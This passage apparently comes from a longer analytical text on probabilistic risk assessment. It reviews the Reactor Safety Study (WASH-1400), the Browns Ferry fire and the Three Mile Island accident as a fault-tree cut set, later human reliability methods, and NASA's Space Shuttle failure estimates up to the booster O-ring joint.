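To test its total, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report cites almost 2,000 reactor-years at commercial and military power reactors with no accident that affected the public, and infers that the accident rate should be below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. This is weak support, since a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would produce such a record about one time in seven. A core melt might also have gone uncounted, since by the team's own account most would not affect the public. Commercial reactors of the type the team studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years.

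### What the study left out

The team mostly analysed accidents that begin while a reactor is running at normal power, as Erdmann and colleagues observe. It did not study accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down for refuelling, when it still produces heat and workers may have taken some of its cooling equipment apart. It left out sabotage because it knew no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try it.

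The study also covered only two designs, the Westinghouse reactor at Surry and the General Electric reactor at Peach Bottom. The team applied its results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, and argued that this would overstate the risk because newer plants had to meet stricter rules. But neither design resembled the Babcock & Wilcox reactor that failed at Three Mile Island in 1979, although small leaks of the kind that began that accident were high on Surry's list. Erdmann's group started event trees for another large pressurised water reactor but could not finish the calculation because it lacked details of the plant's design.

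In a short calculation, the Reactor Safety Study put the earthquake risk very low, at 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, with a range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. It multiplied the frequency of an earthquake of a given strength by the probability that such an earthquake would disable two safety systems. Even if the systems were completely dependent, the result would rise only to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ on firm ground. The estimate therefore depended less on the geometric mean used to account for dependence than on the assumption that a single system had a safety factor of about 20. That assumption required plants to be built as designed, which the team had been unable to confirm.

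The team relied mostly on design rules for other external events. River plants had to survive a hypothetical flood worse than any on record. The team reasoned that designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves they could expect, and it judged the risk from tidal waves and hurricanes negligible without giving a calculation in the main report.

The team argued that such gaps should not matter. A large release requires molten fuel, and fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes. That can happen only through a loss of coolant or a transient, so every serious accident must belong to one of these two classes. This reasoning is sound, but it guarantees only that the top of the tree is complete. The lowest level lists things that can disable the cooling, and logic cannot show that this list is complete.

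### Browns Ferry, March 1975

A fire between the draft and the final report exposed a cause that the draft had missed. On 22 March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry were sealing gaps around the electrical cables that ran from a room below the control room into the reactor building. They used a candle to look for air leaks, since a draught would bend the flame. The candle set fire to the foam sealant, and the draught drew the fire through the wall. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

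Reactors 1 and 2 were both at full power. Reactor 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems because the cables of supposedly separate systems ran close together. Its operators kept the core covered by lowering the pressure and pumping in water with equipment not designed for emergencies. The event was a precursor to a core melt, but the core did not melt and nobody was exposed to a dangerous release.

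The team had already considered fires without calculating their effect. It had concluded that a fire near vital equipment was improbable, that firefighters would limit it, and that cable separation rules would in any case prevent damage leading to a large release. The Browns Ferry fire contradicted the third conclusion most, because the separation had failed to protect reactor 1's emergency cooling.

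In the final report, the team examined how close the fire had come to melting the core. It estimated the frequency of core melt from such fires at about 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, about 20 per cent of the total from all other causes. The team concluded that this figure lay within the uncertainty of its other estimates and did not raise the headline figure. It said its earlier judgement "remains valid", but warned that an analysis of one fire might not apply widely.

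By the team's own numbers, however, fire belonged on the list of dominant sequences. Its estimated contribution of 10⁻⁵ was three times that of large pipe breaks at Surry and larger than that of lost outside power. The estimate may also have been low. If one such fire in about 200 reactor-years was typical, a frequency of 10⁻⁵ implies that only one in 500 would melt a core, which is optimistic given that this fire had disabled all of a reactor's emergency core cooling. The comparison is rough, because one fire is weak evidence of how often such fires happen. Still, the fire is a clearer example of an underrated cause than of an omitted one, because the analysts had considered fire and dismissed it on a judgement they could have tested against a real plant's cable layout.

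### The industry's review and the Lewis report

Erdmann and colleagues reviewed the draft for EPRI. They were not wholly independent, since their employer, Science Applications, had worked on the study and some of them had taken part in it. They thought the method valid and the risk acceptable. But they wrote that the study team had looked constantly for common-cause failures without developing a systematic way to find them, and had done little to show how changes in important assumptions would affect the results. A reader could not easily tell how much of the risk came from faulty equipment, human error or external events.

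They also criticised how the team sorted accidents by the size of the release. To allow for sorting mistakes, the team added 10 per cent of each accident's probability to each neighbouring category and 1 per cent to each category two steps away, without reducing the probability in the original category. An accident could therefore count for up to 122 per cent of its probability. This made the totals somewhat pessimistic and hid which accidents accounted for them. Surry's sixth category contained accidents with a combined probability below 10⁻⁶ but received a value of 6 × 10⁻⁶, mostly carried over from a neighbouring category.

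In 1977 the NRC appointed a more independent group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, published in September 1978, the group judged that event trees and fault trees were the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities when there was adequate data, and that WASH-1400 was a large advance on earlier work. It urged regulators to use the results and complained that they had not given enough attention to the transients, small leaks and human errors that the study had ranked high.

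The Lewis group found errors in both directions and could not say whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was more confident that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty, which Rasmussen's team had put at a factor of five in either direction. The group blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and doubtful statistical methods. It also held that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so an analyst can only try to show that the missing parts are small. Better failure data would remove the objection about thin data, but not this one.

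Its harshest criticism was of the executive summary, which it thought misrepresented the report and invited misuse. In the summary, 100 reactors are about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people, but the graphs count only deaths soon after the accident. According to a table in the summary, an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would also cause 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades.

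In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also accepted that the review of the draft had been inadequate. It did not reject the method or the individual accident sequences, and it let its staff keep using them with caution. The list of sequences was better supported than the overall estimate. Errors that affect all the estimates alike can leave the ranking of sequences unchanged, but the ranking is no help with a sequence that is missing from it.

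### Pruned fault trees

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether readers of a fault tree notice when an important branch is missing. Their example was a car that will not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting, fuel and ignition systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. The researchers asked people to imagine 100 failures to start and estimate how many would come from each branch.

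Other groups saw the tree with three of its main branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the table's expected figure for that branch is the first group's answer for it plus their answers for the three removed branches.

| Branches removed | "All other problems", expected | "All other problems", actual |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
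| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The answers rose by about a sixth as much as they should have in the first pruned group and by a little over a quarter as much in the second. People moved most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26 to 43 per cent. Professional car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. In another test, people gave a branch more total weight when it was split in two.

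The experiment is limited evidence about reactors. It compared participants' estimates with other people's guesses, not with the real causes of breakdowns, and some participants may have reasonably put a missing cause under a related branch, such as a faulty starter under the battery. They were also judging a finished tree, whereas Rasmussen's analysts spent three years building theirs. But the result applies directly to reviewers, who see the finished tree. It also matters for interpreting the total in WASH-1400, which sums the listed sequences and has no branch for "all other problems". A reader correcting for omissions would have had to estimate that figure, and the experiment suggests that most people would have made it much too small.

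## Three Mile Island, 1979

In March 1979, two months after the NRC stopped relying on the overall risk figure in WASH-1400, the Three Mile Island 2 reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water through a small opening and part of its core melted. Its owner, Metropolitan Edison, had put the Babcock & Wilcox reactor into commercial service only three months earlier. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate. The commission reported that October, and its staff also compared the accident with the predictions in WASH-1400.

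### The accident

The reactor was at 97 per cent power when a pump in its feedwater system stopped, 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March. Feedwater removes the reactor's heat by boiling in the steam generators. Within two seconds the safety system had shut down the turbine and the electric generator, according to the Commission's narrative, which the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert reprints in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*.

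With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure rose. At three seconds a relief valve opened on the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the rest of the cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. At eight seconds the control rods dropped and the chain reaction stopped, although the fuel still gave off heat. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the valve's electrical control had power.

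The emergency feedwater pumps had meanwhile started as designed, but someone had left a valve closed on each of the two emergency lines, probably after a test two days earlier. The plant's licence did not allow it to run in that condition. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but did not notice the two lights showing that the valves were closed. Operators testified that a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody has explained why he missed the other. The President's Commission found that crews did not systematically check the valves at shift changes. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes.

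About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, the part of the emergency cooling system that can force water into a reactor still under pressure. It delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators judged how much water the whole system held by the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. A rising level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water, but this time the leak was at the top of the pressurizer itself. As steam escaped there and the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer.

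The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a system without a steam cushion is hard to control and pressure surges can damage it. About four and a half minutes into the accident, they stopped one injection pump and throttled the other, cutting the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. At eight minutes, an operator found the closed feedwater valves and opened them.

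Water kept escaping through the relief valve, and the large pumps that circulated water through the core began to vibrate because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched off two of the pumps after 73 minutes and the other two after 100 minutes. Steam then collected at the top of the reactor, and the water level fell below the top of the fuel. At about two hours and 20 minutes, someone closed the block valve, a backup valve on the same pipe as the relief valve, which stopped the leak. The operators did not restore stable cooling until the evening. The containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. When engineers examined the core several years later, they found that about half of it had melted.

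### The accident as a cut set

Four events were enough to damage the core, and the accident needed all four:

core damage = F × V × B × H

F is the loss of main feedwater, which made the relief valve open, and V is that valve sticking open. B is the operators' failure to close the block valve in time, an error of omission. H is their decision to throttle the injection, an error of commission. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve if injection had run at full flow. If the operators had closed the block valve early, the leak would have stopped while the core still had plenty of water.

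The closed emergency feedwater valves do not belong in this minimal cut set, although they drew much attention afterwards. The Commission concluded that the eight-minute delay they caused distracted the operators but had no significant effect on the outcome. Switching off the large circulation pumps did matter, but it resulted from the loss of water and was not a separate coincidence.

The misleading light belongs one level below B, as one reason why nobody closed the block valve. Another is that a hot pipe beyond the relief valve, which might have alerted the crew that the valve was stuck, was normal at this plant. Metropolitan Edison's procedures told operators to close the block valve whenever that pipe was hotter than 130°F, a sign of leakage. The Commission found that the temperature had been well above that before the accident and that the block valve was still open. If the company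 had followed its procedure, the block valve would already have been closed that morning, and the relief valve could have stuck open without letting any water out.

A cut set of order four looks improbable if an analyst treats its events as independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses feedwater once a year, the relief valve sticks one time in 100, and each of the two human errors has a probability of one in 100. The frequency of the cut set is then one in a million per reactor-year. In the accident, however, both errors came from the same misunderstanding. The operators did not know that they had a leak, and the stuck valve itself produced the high water level that misled them. If a stuck valve and a false light led crews to make both errors half the time, the frequency would be one in 200 per reactor-year, which is 5,000 times the estimate that assumes independence.

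Some investigators blamed operator error for the accident. The President's Commission agreed that it would have been minor if the operators or their supervisors had kept the emergency cooling on, but denied that this was the fundamental cause and pointed to the conditions that had confused them. One supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The cause of the mistake matters for risk assessment as well as for blame. If the training and instruments would lead most crews to the same mistake, its probability is high, and an analyst could discover this in advance by studying the plant.

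### What WASH-1400 contained

Rasmussen's study had already covered much of the accident. The Commission's staff compared the two in *TMI-2 Reports Summary* (1979). His team had discussed a pressurizer relief valve that fails to close, and had estimated from experience with real valves how often this would happen. They had written that emergency core cooling would normally come on, that a failure to remove heat could melt the core, and that operators would have to act to prevent this. They had also ranked small leaks above large pipe breaks.

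But the study assumed that once injection had started, the operators would leave it running for as long as the reactor needed it. Its fault trees had no event for operators turning down working pumps.

The study estimated about one small leak per 1,000 reactor-years at Surry. If operators wrongly cut back the injection in one leak out of 100, and the core melted each time they did, this would add roughly 10⁻⁵ to the yearly frequency of core melt. If they cut it back in one leak out of ten, it would add roughly 10⁻⁴, more than the study's total estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for Surry.

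The study also analyzed a different reactor, Surry, whose Westinghouse steam generators held much more water than those at Three Mile Island, so a loss of feedwater raised the reactor's pressure more slowly. On Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the relief valve was also set to open below the pressure that triggered a scram. Ordinary disturbances therefore opened the valve often, and each opening was another chance for it to stick. After the accident, the NRC had owners change the settings so that the reactor would scram before the valve opened.

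Surry was not necessarily safer in every respect. Many Westinghouse plants started injection automatically only when low pressure coincided with a low water level in the pressurizer. With a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the level might never fall, and the operators would have had to start injection manually. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC told owners to correct this too. The weakness was easy to overlook because the small leaks in the study's tree were mostly holes in pipes, which lower both the pressure and the level.

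### Davis-Besse, September 1977

A very similar event had happened 18 months before. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, in Ohio, lost its normal feedwater. Its emergency feedwater worked badly, the relief valve stuck open and the water level in the pressurizer rose. *Sabotage may have started Three Mile Island accident*, an article on the blog Atomic Insights, describes the plant as nearly identical to Three Mile Island 2. That description is better supported than the article's sabotage theory, which the official inquiries did not adopt.

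The operators at Davis-Besse also cut off the injection when they saw the level rise. The core survived because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power, so the fuel gave off much less heat, and because the crew recognised the leak and closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. F, V and H therefore all occurred at Davis-Besse, and closing the valve in time prevented B. This was about as complete a precursor as an analyst could find without an accident.

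Several people recognized the danger before the accident. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memoranda warning that operators elsewhere might also stop injection too early, and in February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, proposed instructions on when crews could safely stop it. Colleagues objected that his proposal might let the pressurizer fill, and the company had sent its customers no new instructions by the time of the accident. Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately concluded that the pressurizer's water level could mislead operators during a small leak. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his agency about Davis-Besse and reached two of its commissioners only days before the accident.

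The failure went beyond one unanswered memorandum. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations and reported that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time. Most had seemed unimportant under the agency's approach to licensing. The President's Commission staff added that the NRC had assumed systems built for the largest pipe breaks would also handle smaller ones.

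### Thirteen per cent

The Commission's staff also asked whether the accident's timing was consistent with the study's probabilities. American power reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years. The staff calculated that the study's best estimates implied a 13 per cent chance of an accident by then, and an 80 per cent chance that such an accident would be in a pressurised water reactor. The study's upper-bound estimates implied an 80 per cent chance of an accident by then. The staff concluded that the accident was within the bounds of the predictions.

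The formula from the first section, 1 − exp(−fT), gives the accident rates that these results imply. A chance of 13 per cent in 400 reactor-years requires a frequency of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 2,900. A chance of 80 per cent requires about 4 × 10⁻³, or one in 250. The study's frequency for core melt was far lower, and gives a much smaller chance:

| Frequency used | Per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years |
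|---|---|---|
| Core melt, best estimate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% |
| Core melt, upper value | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 11% |
| Staff's class of accident, best estimate | about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13% |
| Staff's class of accident, upper bound | about 4 × 10⁻³ | 80% |

The staff must therefore have counted more than core melts. WASH-1400 also listed accidents that release some radioactivity from the fuel without melting it, at about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for pressurised water reactors and 10⁻⁴ for boiling water reactors. Adding core melts raises the rates to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If each type of reactor had supplied half of the 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident would be 12 per cent, and an accident that did happen would have a 79 per cent chance of being in a pressurised water reactor. These figures are so close to the staff's results that the staff probably used the same categories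 or similar ones.

*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a Los Alamos paper, also judged the accident by the size of its release. It found that WASH-1400's probability for such a release was consistent with an accident after about 400 reactor-years, and it predicted health effects too small to measure.

This was a reasonable way to classify the accident in 1979, when nobody knew that so much of the core had melted. The comparison is less favourable now that the extent of the melting is known. Both the 13 per cent and the 2 per cent are defensible, because half the core melted but little radioactivity escaped. The 2 per cent figure, which counts the accident as a core melt, is better for judging how well the study predicted failures of cooling. It casts some doubt on the study's estimate without refuting it, and at the study's upper value the chance rises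 to 11 per cent.

Pooling all the reactors also favours the study. Babcock & Wilcox plants had supplied less than a tenth of the 400 reactor-years, and at the study's core-melt frequency the chance of a melt in 40 reactor-years is only 0.2 per cent. But counting only those plants is biased against the study, because it singles out a manufacturer after its reactor failed, and any accident would have happened at some manufacturer's reactor.

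### Vindication and miss

Historians and risk analysts often cite the accident as a vindication of WASH-1400. Wellock writes that the study had identified the main weaknesses that led to the accident, and the Commission's staff thought the NRC should have expected an accident of this kind. The staff blamed the regulators more than the analysts, because regulators and industry had kept concentrating on large pipe breaks and the NRC had taken the study as confirmation that it had regulated well. The study had given little emphasis to accidents like Three Mile Island, because they contribute less to public risk than severe core melts. The staff added that few people had the training to apply the study's method, and that the commissioners' criticism of it had left the NRC's own analysts with little motivation to use it.

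All this supports the study's ranking of accident types, but it does not show that the study contained this accident. An owner working down the list of dominant sequences at Surry might have improved the injection pumps and made it harder to set the recirculation valves wrongly. Neither change would have stopped a crew from throttling injection that was working. Training for small leaks might have, but only if the instructors had realised that a leak at the top of the pressurizer raises the water level there, which was not in the tree.

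The four kinds of miss apply to different events in the accident:

| Event | Part in the accident | Treatment before the accident | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main feedwater stops | Started it | In the study as a transient | None |
| Emergency feedwater valves closed | Did not change the outcome | In the study as a failure of backup feedwater | None that mattered |
| Relief valve sticks open | Necessary | In the study, using data from real valves | Underrated for Babcock & Wilcox reactors |
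| Block valve left open | Necessary | An error of omission, a kind the study modelled | No clear miss |
| Injection throttled | Necessary | Absent from the study | Omitted |
| The same pattern at Davis-Besse | Warning | Memoranda at the manufacturer and concerns inside the NRC | Found but not acted on |

The relief valve can be called underrated only because the team applied its results to reactors it had not analysed. There is no good evidence that anyone wrongly treated the two human errors as independent. That mistake was a real danger, but the study could not have made it because it lacked a probability needed for the multiplication.

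Davis-Besse happened two years after the final report, so Rasmussen's team could not have used it. By early 1979, however, people in several offices had the knowledge needed to add the omitted event. A revised tree might have helped to bring that knowledge together, but a one-page instruction to operators would have done more, and writing it would not have required a tree.

### Errors of commission after 1979

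The first remedies changed what operators saw and did. Plants installed instruments that showed the relief valve's true position and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Under new emergency procedures, crews could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first diagnosing the accident, and could stop injection only after meeting set conditions. Such rules can prevent wrong actions that no analyst has listed, because they do not depend on an analyst foreseeing the crew's misunderstanding.

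The assessments changed more slowly. Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates the probabilities of what people do or fail to do. *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues, 1995), a report for the NRC, found that the PRAs of the time still covered mainly omissions, even in the examinations that the NRC had required of every plant. The accidents and incidents it reviewed, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three American events between 1992 and 1994, had involved errors of commission, in which operators switched off safety equipment or started the wrong system or procedure. The report concluded that a PRA without such actions could reflect only part of the risk.

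The group limited the problem in two ways. An analyst needs to model only wrong actions that degrade a safety function or other equipment important to risk, which excludes most mistakes an operator might make. Among the remaining actions, the group gave priority to those that lead to further errors, since these would most distort an analysis that treated errors as independent.

The next report from the same project set out a working method. Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, in *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)* (1996), started from the idea that conditions often set people up to fail. They called a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes an error likely an "error-forcing context". A misleading instrument is a plant condition, and a poorly written procedure is a human factor. In simplified form, the probability of a human failure is then a sum over such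 contexts:

P(failure) = Σ P(context) × P(wrong action, given that context)

Older methods typically started with a basic error rate for a task and adjusted it for stress or poor design. In ATHEANA, most of the work is finding the contexts that make errors likely and estimating how often those contexts occur.

Cooper's group tried the method on a newer PRA of Surry, which included only errors of omission. They took a small loss of coolant and asked how operators might defeat high-pressure injection. They chose the case in which operators stop it because they mistakenly believe that the plant meets the conditions in their procedures for doing so. The context for this error was a stuck-open relief valve that makes the pressurizer's level misleading, together with human factors and errors in processing information. They estimated a failure probability of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, about one in 1,300, and a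 core damage frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

If the second figure is the first multiplied by the frequency of the leak, the group assumed one such leak in about 50 reactor-years. In the PRA they started from, the frequency of core damage from causes inside the plant was about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so this one wrong action would have raised it by more than a third. An error of commission missing from a PRA could therefore be a dominant cut set even at a plant whose operators had new procedures and 17 years of warnings about Three Mile Island.

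The trial is weaker evidence that the method can find unfamiliar errors. Cooper's group described it as a proof of concept, and their example is so close to Three Mile Island that they already knew which safety function to examine and how a crew might be misled. A stricter test would give analysts a plant without a famous accident and compare the wrong actions they list with those that crews later make. The probability also depends on judgements about how often the misleading context arises, and there are few data on that.

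### What operating events show

In a later study for the NRC, *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), a team at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory reviewed 48 safety-significant events at American plants, mostly from 1992 to 2000. The team set aside 11 events in which human performance had played no part. The other 37 contained 270 human errors, about seven per event, and every event had more than one. In the events for which the team calculated the increase in the risk of core damage, human error accounted for 62 per cent of the increase on average.

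Four out of five errors were latent, meaning people had made them before the event and their effects stayed hidden until it began. Errors in design or design changes appeared in 81 per cent of the events, and the latent errors also included failures to correct known problems. The closed feedwater valves and the long-tolerated leak at Three Mile Island were typical in being latent, but throttling the injection was an active error, made during the response. Going by error counts, analysts would worry more about maintenance and design than about crews switching off safety systems.

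But the sample is biased towards that conclusion. Apart from the 11 events set aside, it consists of precursors, and many of these may have stopped short of core damage because the operators responded correctly. If wrong actions by the crew turn precursors into accidents, such actions will be rare among precursors and common among accidents. The count is also little guide to how much harm each error can do. The 62 per cent figure is similarly limited, because the team had already excluded the events without human error.

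The team ran the calculation for only 23 of the 37 significant events in the sample, because the other 14 involved operating modes or conditions that the NRC's standard risk models did not cover. In the 23 events, the team found that multiple errors often contributed to one or more basic events in the model. It recommended closer attention to how human reliability analysis represents dependence between errors.

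The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) describes the agency's newer method, which divides a human action into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating between teams. Failure at any stage can make the action fail. The analyst chooses the relevant failures, adjusts their probabilities using 20 factors, including staffing, training, procedures and the design of the controls, and then adds the chance that the crew runs out of time. The NRC's staff intend the method to cover situations that older methods did not, such as external events and reactors that are shut down or at low power.

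This structure suits the mistake at Three Mile Island, where the crew noticed the water level but misunderstood it. In principle, an analyst could use it for an error of commission, but both of the report's worked examples are omissions. In one, operators fail to start an emergency form of cooling, and in the other, they fail to reduce the reactor's pressure. The process typically starts from an existing PRA, and the analyst then identifies the human failures in a scenario. Someone still has to think of the wrong action before they can use the method to estimate its probability.

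Fire PRAs are a partial exception. A fire can damage cables and produce false readings, and American fire PRA standards call for analysts to look for harmful actions that such readings could provoke. The search is manageable because the analyst can start from a list of instruments and consider what a crew would do if each one were wrong.

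## The Space Shuttle estimates, Challenger and Columbia, 1967–2011

While nuclear engineers argued about the probabilities in WASH-1400, NASA had largely stopped calculating its own. It had turned against such figures during the Apollo Moon programme.

In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch pad rehearsal. Investigators found that nobody had identified the danger of keeping combustible materials near ignition sources in a pure-oxygen cabin. The fire and their own calculations alarmed Apollo's engineers. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that a NASA PRA put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The head of the agency feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

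The estimate was far too pessimistic. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven crews came home. If each mission had a 5 per cent chance of success, six or more successes would happen about one time in ten million. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes the error to the analysts' habit of entering a deliberately cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of a best estimate. Suppose a spacecraft needs 100 subsystems to work, and each fails once in 1,000 missions. The spacecraft succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, but if the analyst enters three failures in 100 for each subsystem, the calculated chance of success falls below 5 per cent.

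NASA's managers gave up the method instead of correcting its inputs, and a few years later some of them were quoting failure probabilities of one in 100,000 or one in a million per flight with little to support them.

### Lists of critical items

For the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers listed the ways each part could fail and recorded the worst result. If that was the loss of the crew or vehicle, they classed the part as Criticality 1, or as Criticality 1R if it had a backup. NASA's policy was not to fly with such parts, so each one that the designers could not eliminate needed a waiver and a written reason for keeping it. The National Research Council committee that audited the system after the Challenger accident thought that engineers used these reasons to justify the existing design and made little effort to find ways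 of removing the hazard (*Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management*, 1988).

In fault-tree terms, a Criticality 1 part is a cut set of order one. The list was therefore a partial catalogue of cut sets, but it had no probabilities and so could not show which ones were dominant. It could also mislead anyone who read the classes as a ranking. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the audit, gives an invented example of a part whose backup is out of order one time in 100 and fails five times in 100 when needed. With the other figures assumed in the appendix, this part is about 60 times as likely to destroy the shuttle as a second part that has no backup but rarely fails.

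Engineers also worked through the list one part and one subsystem at a time, so they could easily miss a failure that began in one subsystem and did its damage in another.

### From 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000

NASA had no full PRA of the shuttle before the Challenger accident. Existing estimates were judgements or came from small studies done for particular purposes. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

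Outsiders had also made estimates, and *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists two. In 1982 a contractor, the J. H. Wiggins Company, relied on engineering judgement and estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax of another firm, SERA, redid the estimate, relying more on failure data, and got about 1 in 35. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one loss by the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost.

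| Source | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 | 52% |

The accident is strong evidence against the managers' figure and fairly strong evidence against the Wiggins range. It cannot show whether the engineers' estimate or Weatherwax's is more accurate.

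Most of the disagreement was about the solid-fuel boosters. The range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or one in 25. Feynman thought that one in 50 was fairer for a mature design, that great care might bring the failure rate below one in 100, and that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle carried two boosters, which doubled the risk.

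NASA had the same history but set it aside. Some shuttles were to carry spacecraft powered by plutonium, so the agency needed to know how likely a launch accident was. According to Jones, the record available to the first study showed about one booster failure in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Air Force reviewers objected that NASA had no quantitative justification for the change. Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that NASA required analysts in these early studies to use the opinions of its own experts, who put the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis of the booster. NASA officials argued that the record came from unmanned rockets and that, for a vehicle with a crew, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it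 ought to be.

Feynman found the same spread in estimates for the shuttle's main engines. Managers again gave 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant one or two in 100. Feynman's own estimate allowed for faults that nobody had yet found. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 flights of a single engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times, three of them in the second half of that period. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which gives one in 500 per engine per flight before counting any known problem. The method is crude, but unlike the total in WASH-1400, it includes a figure for "all other problems".

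### Two O-rings in one joint

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with fuel. Workers connected the segments at the launch site, at what engineers called field joints, three to a booster. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep the hot gas in. The primary ring was supposed to make the seal, and the secondary ring was supposed to hold if the primary failed. On that understanding the cut set for a leaking joint was of order two:

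joint leaks = primary ring fails × secondary ring fails

When the booster ignited, the pressure inside made the steel casing bulge between the joints, and each joint bent slightly. This joint rotation widened the gap that the rings had to fill. Before the accident, engineers had rated how likely the secondary ring, which was the backup, was to fail if hot gas burned through the primary. They rated the chance low in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, medium until 330 milliseconds and high after that.

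In 1982 NASA moved the joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, so the secondary ring no longer officially counted as a backup. Flights continued under a waiver. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, still regarded the joint as redundant because the secondary ring had sometimes held when the primary failed.

Cold weather affected the timing because cold rubber is stiff and takes longer to press into its seat. On the night before the Challenger launch, a Thiokol engineer explained to NASA in a chart that the longer the primary ring took to seat, the closer the joint would come to the point where the secondary ring could no longer seal either. Because the joint rotated on every launch, a single event, a launch in the cold, could delay the primary ring until the secondary was useless, much as a shared cause can stop two pumps. This in effect reduced the cut set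 from order two to order one. Failure was still not certain, but it no longer required a second independent failure.

There had been warnings in 1985. In January, a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Hot gas eroded primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached one of the secondary rings. A later review concluded that the low temperature had made gas more likely to blow past the primary ring. In April, a primary ring in a different kind of joint, at the booster's nozzle, failed to seal, and the secondary ring behind it eroded but held. In July, a Thiokol engineer wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, success or failure would be a "jump ball".

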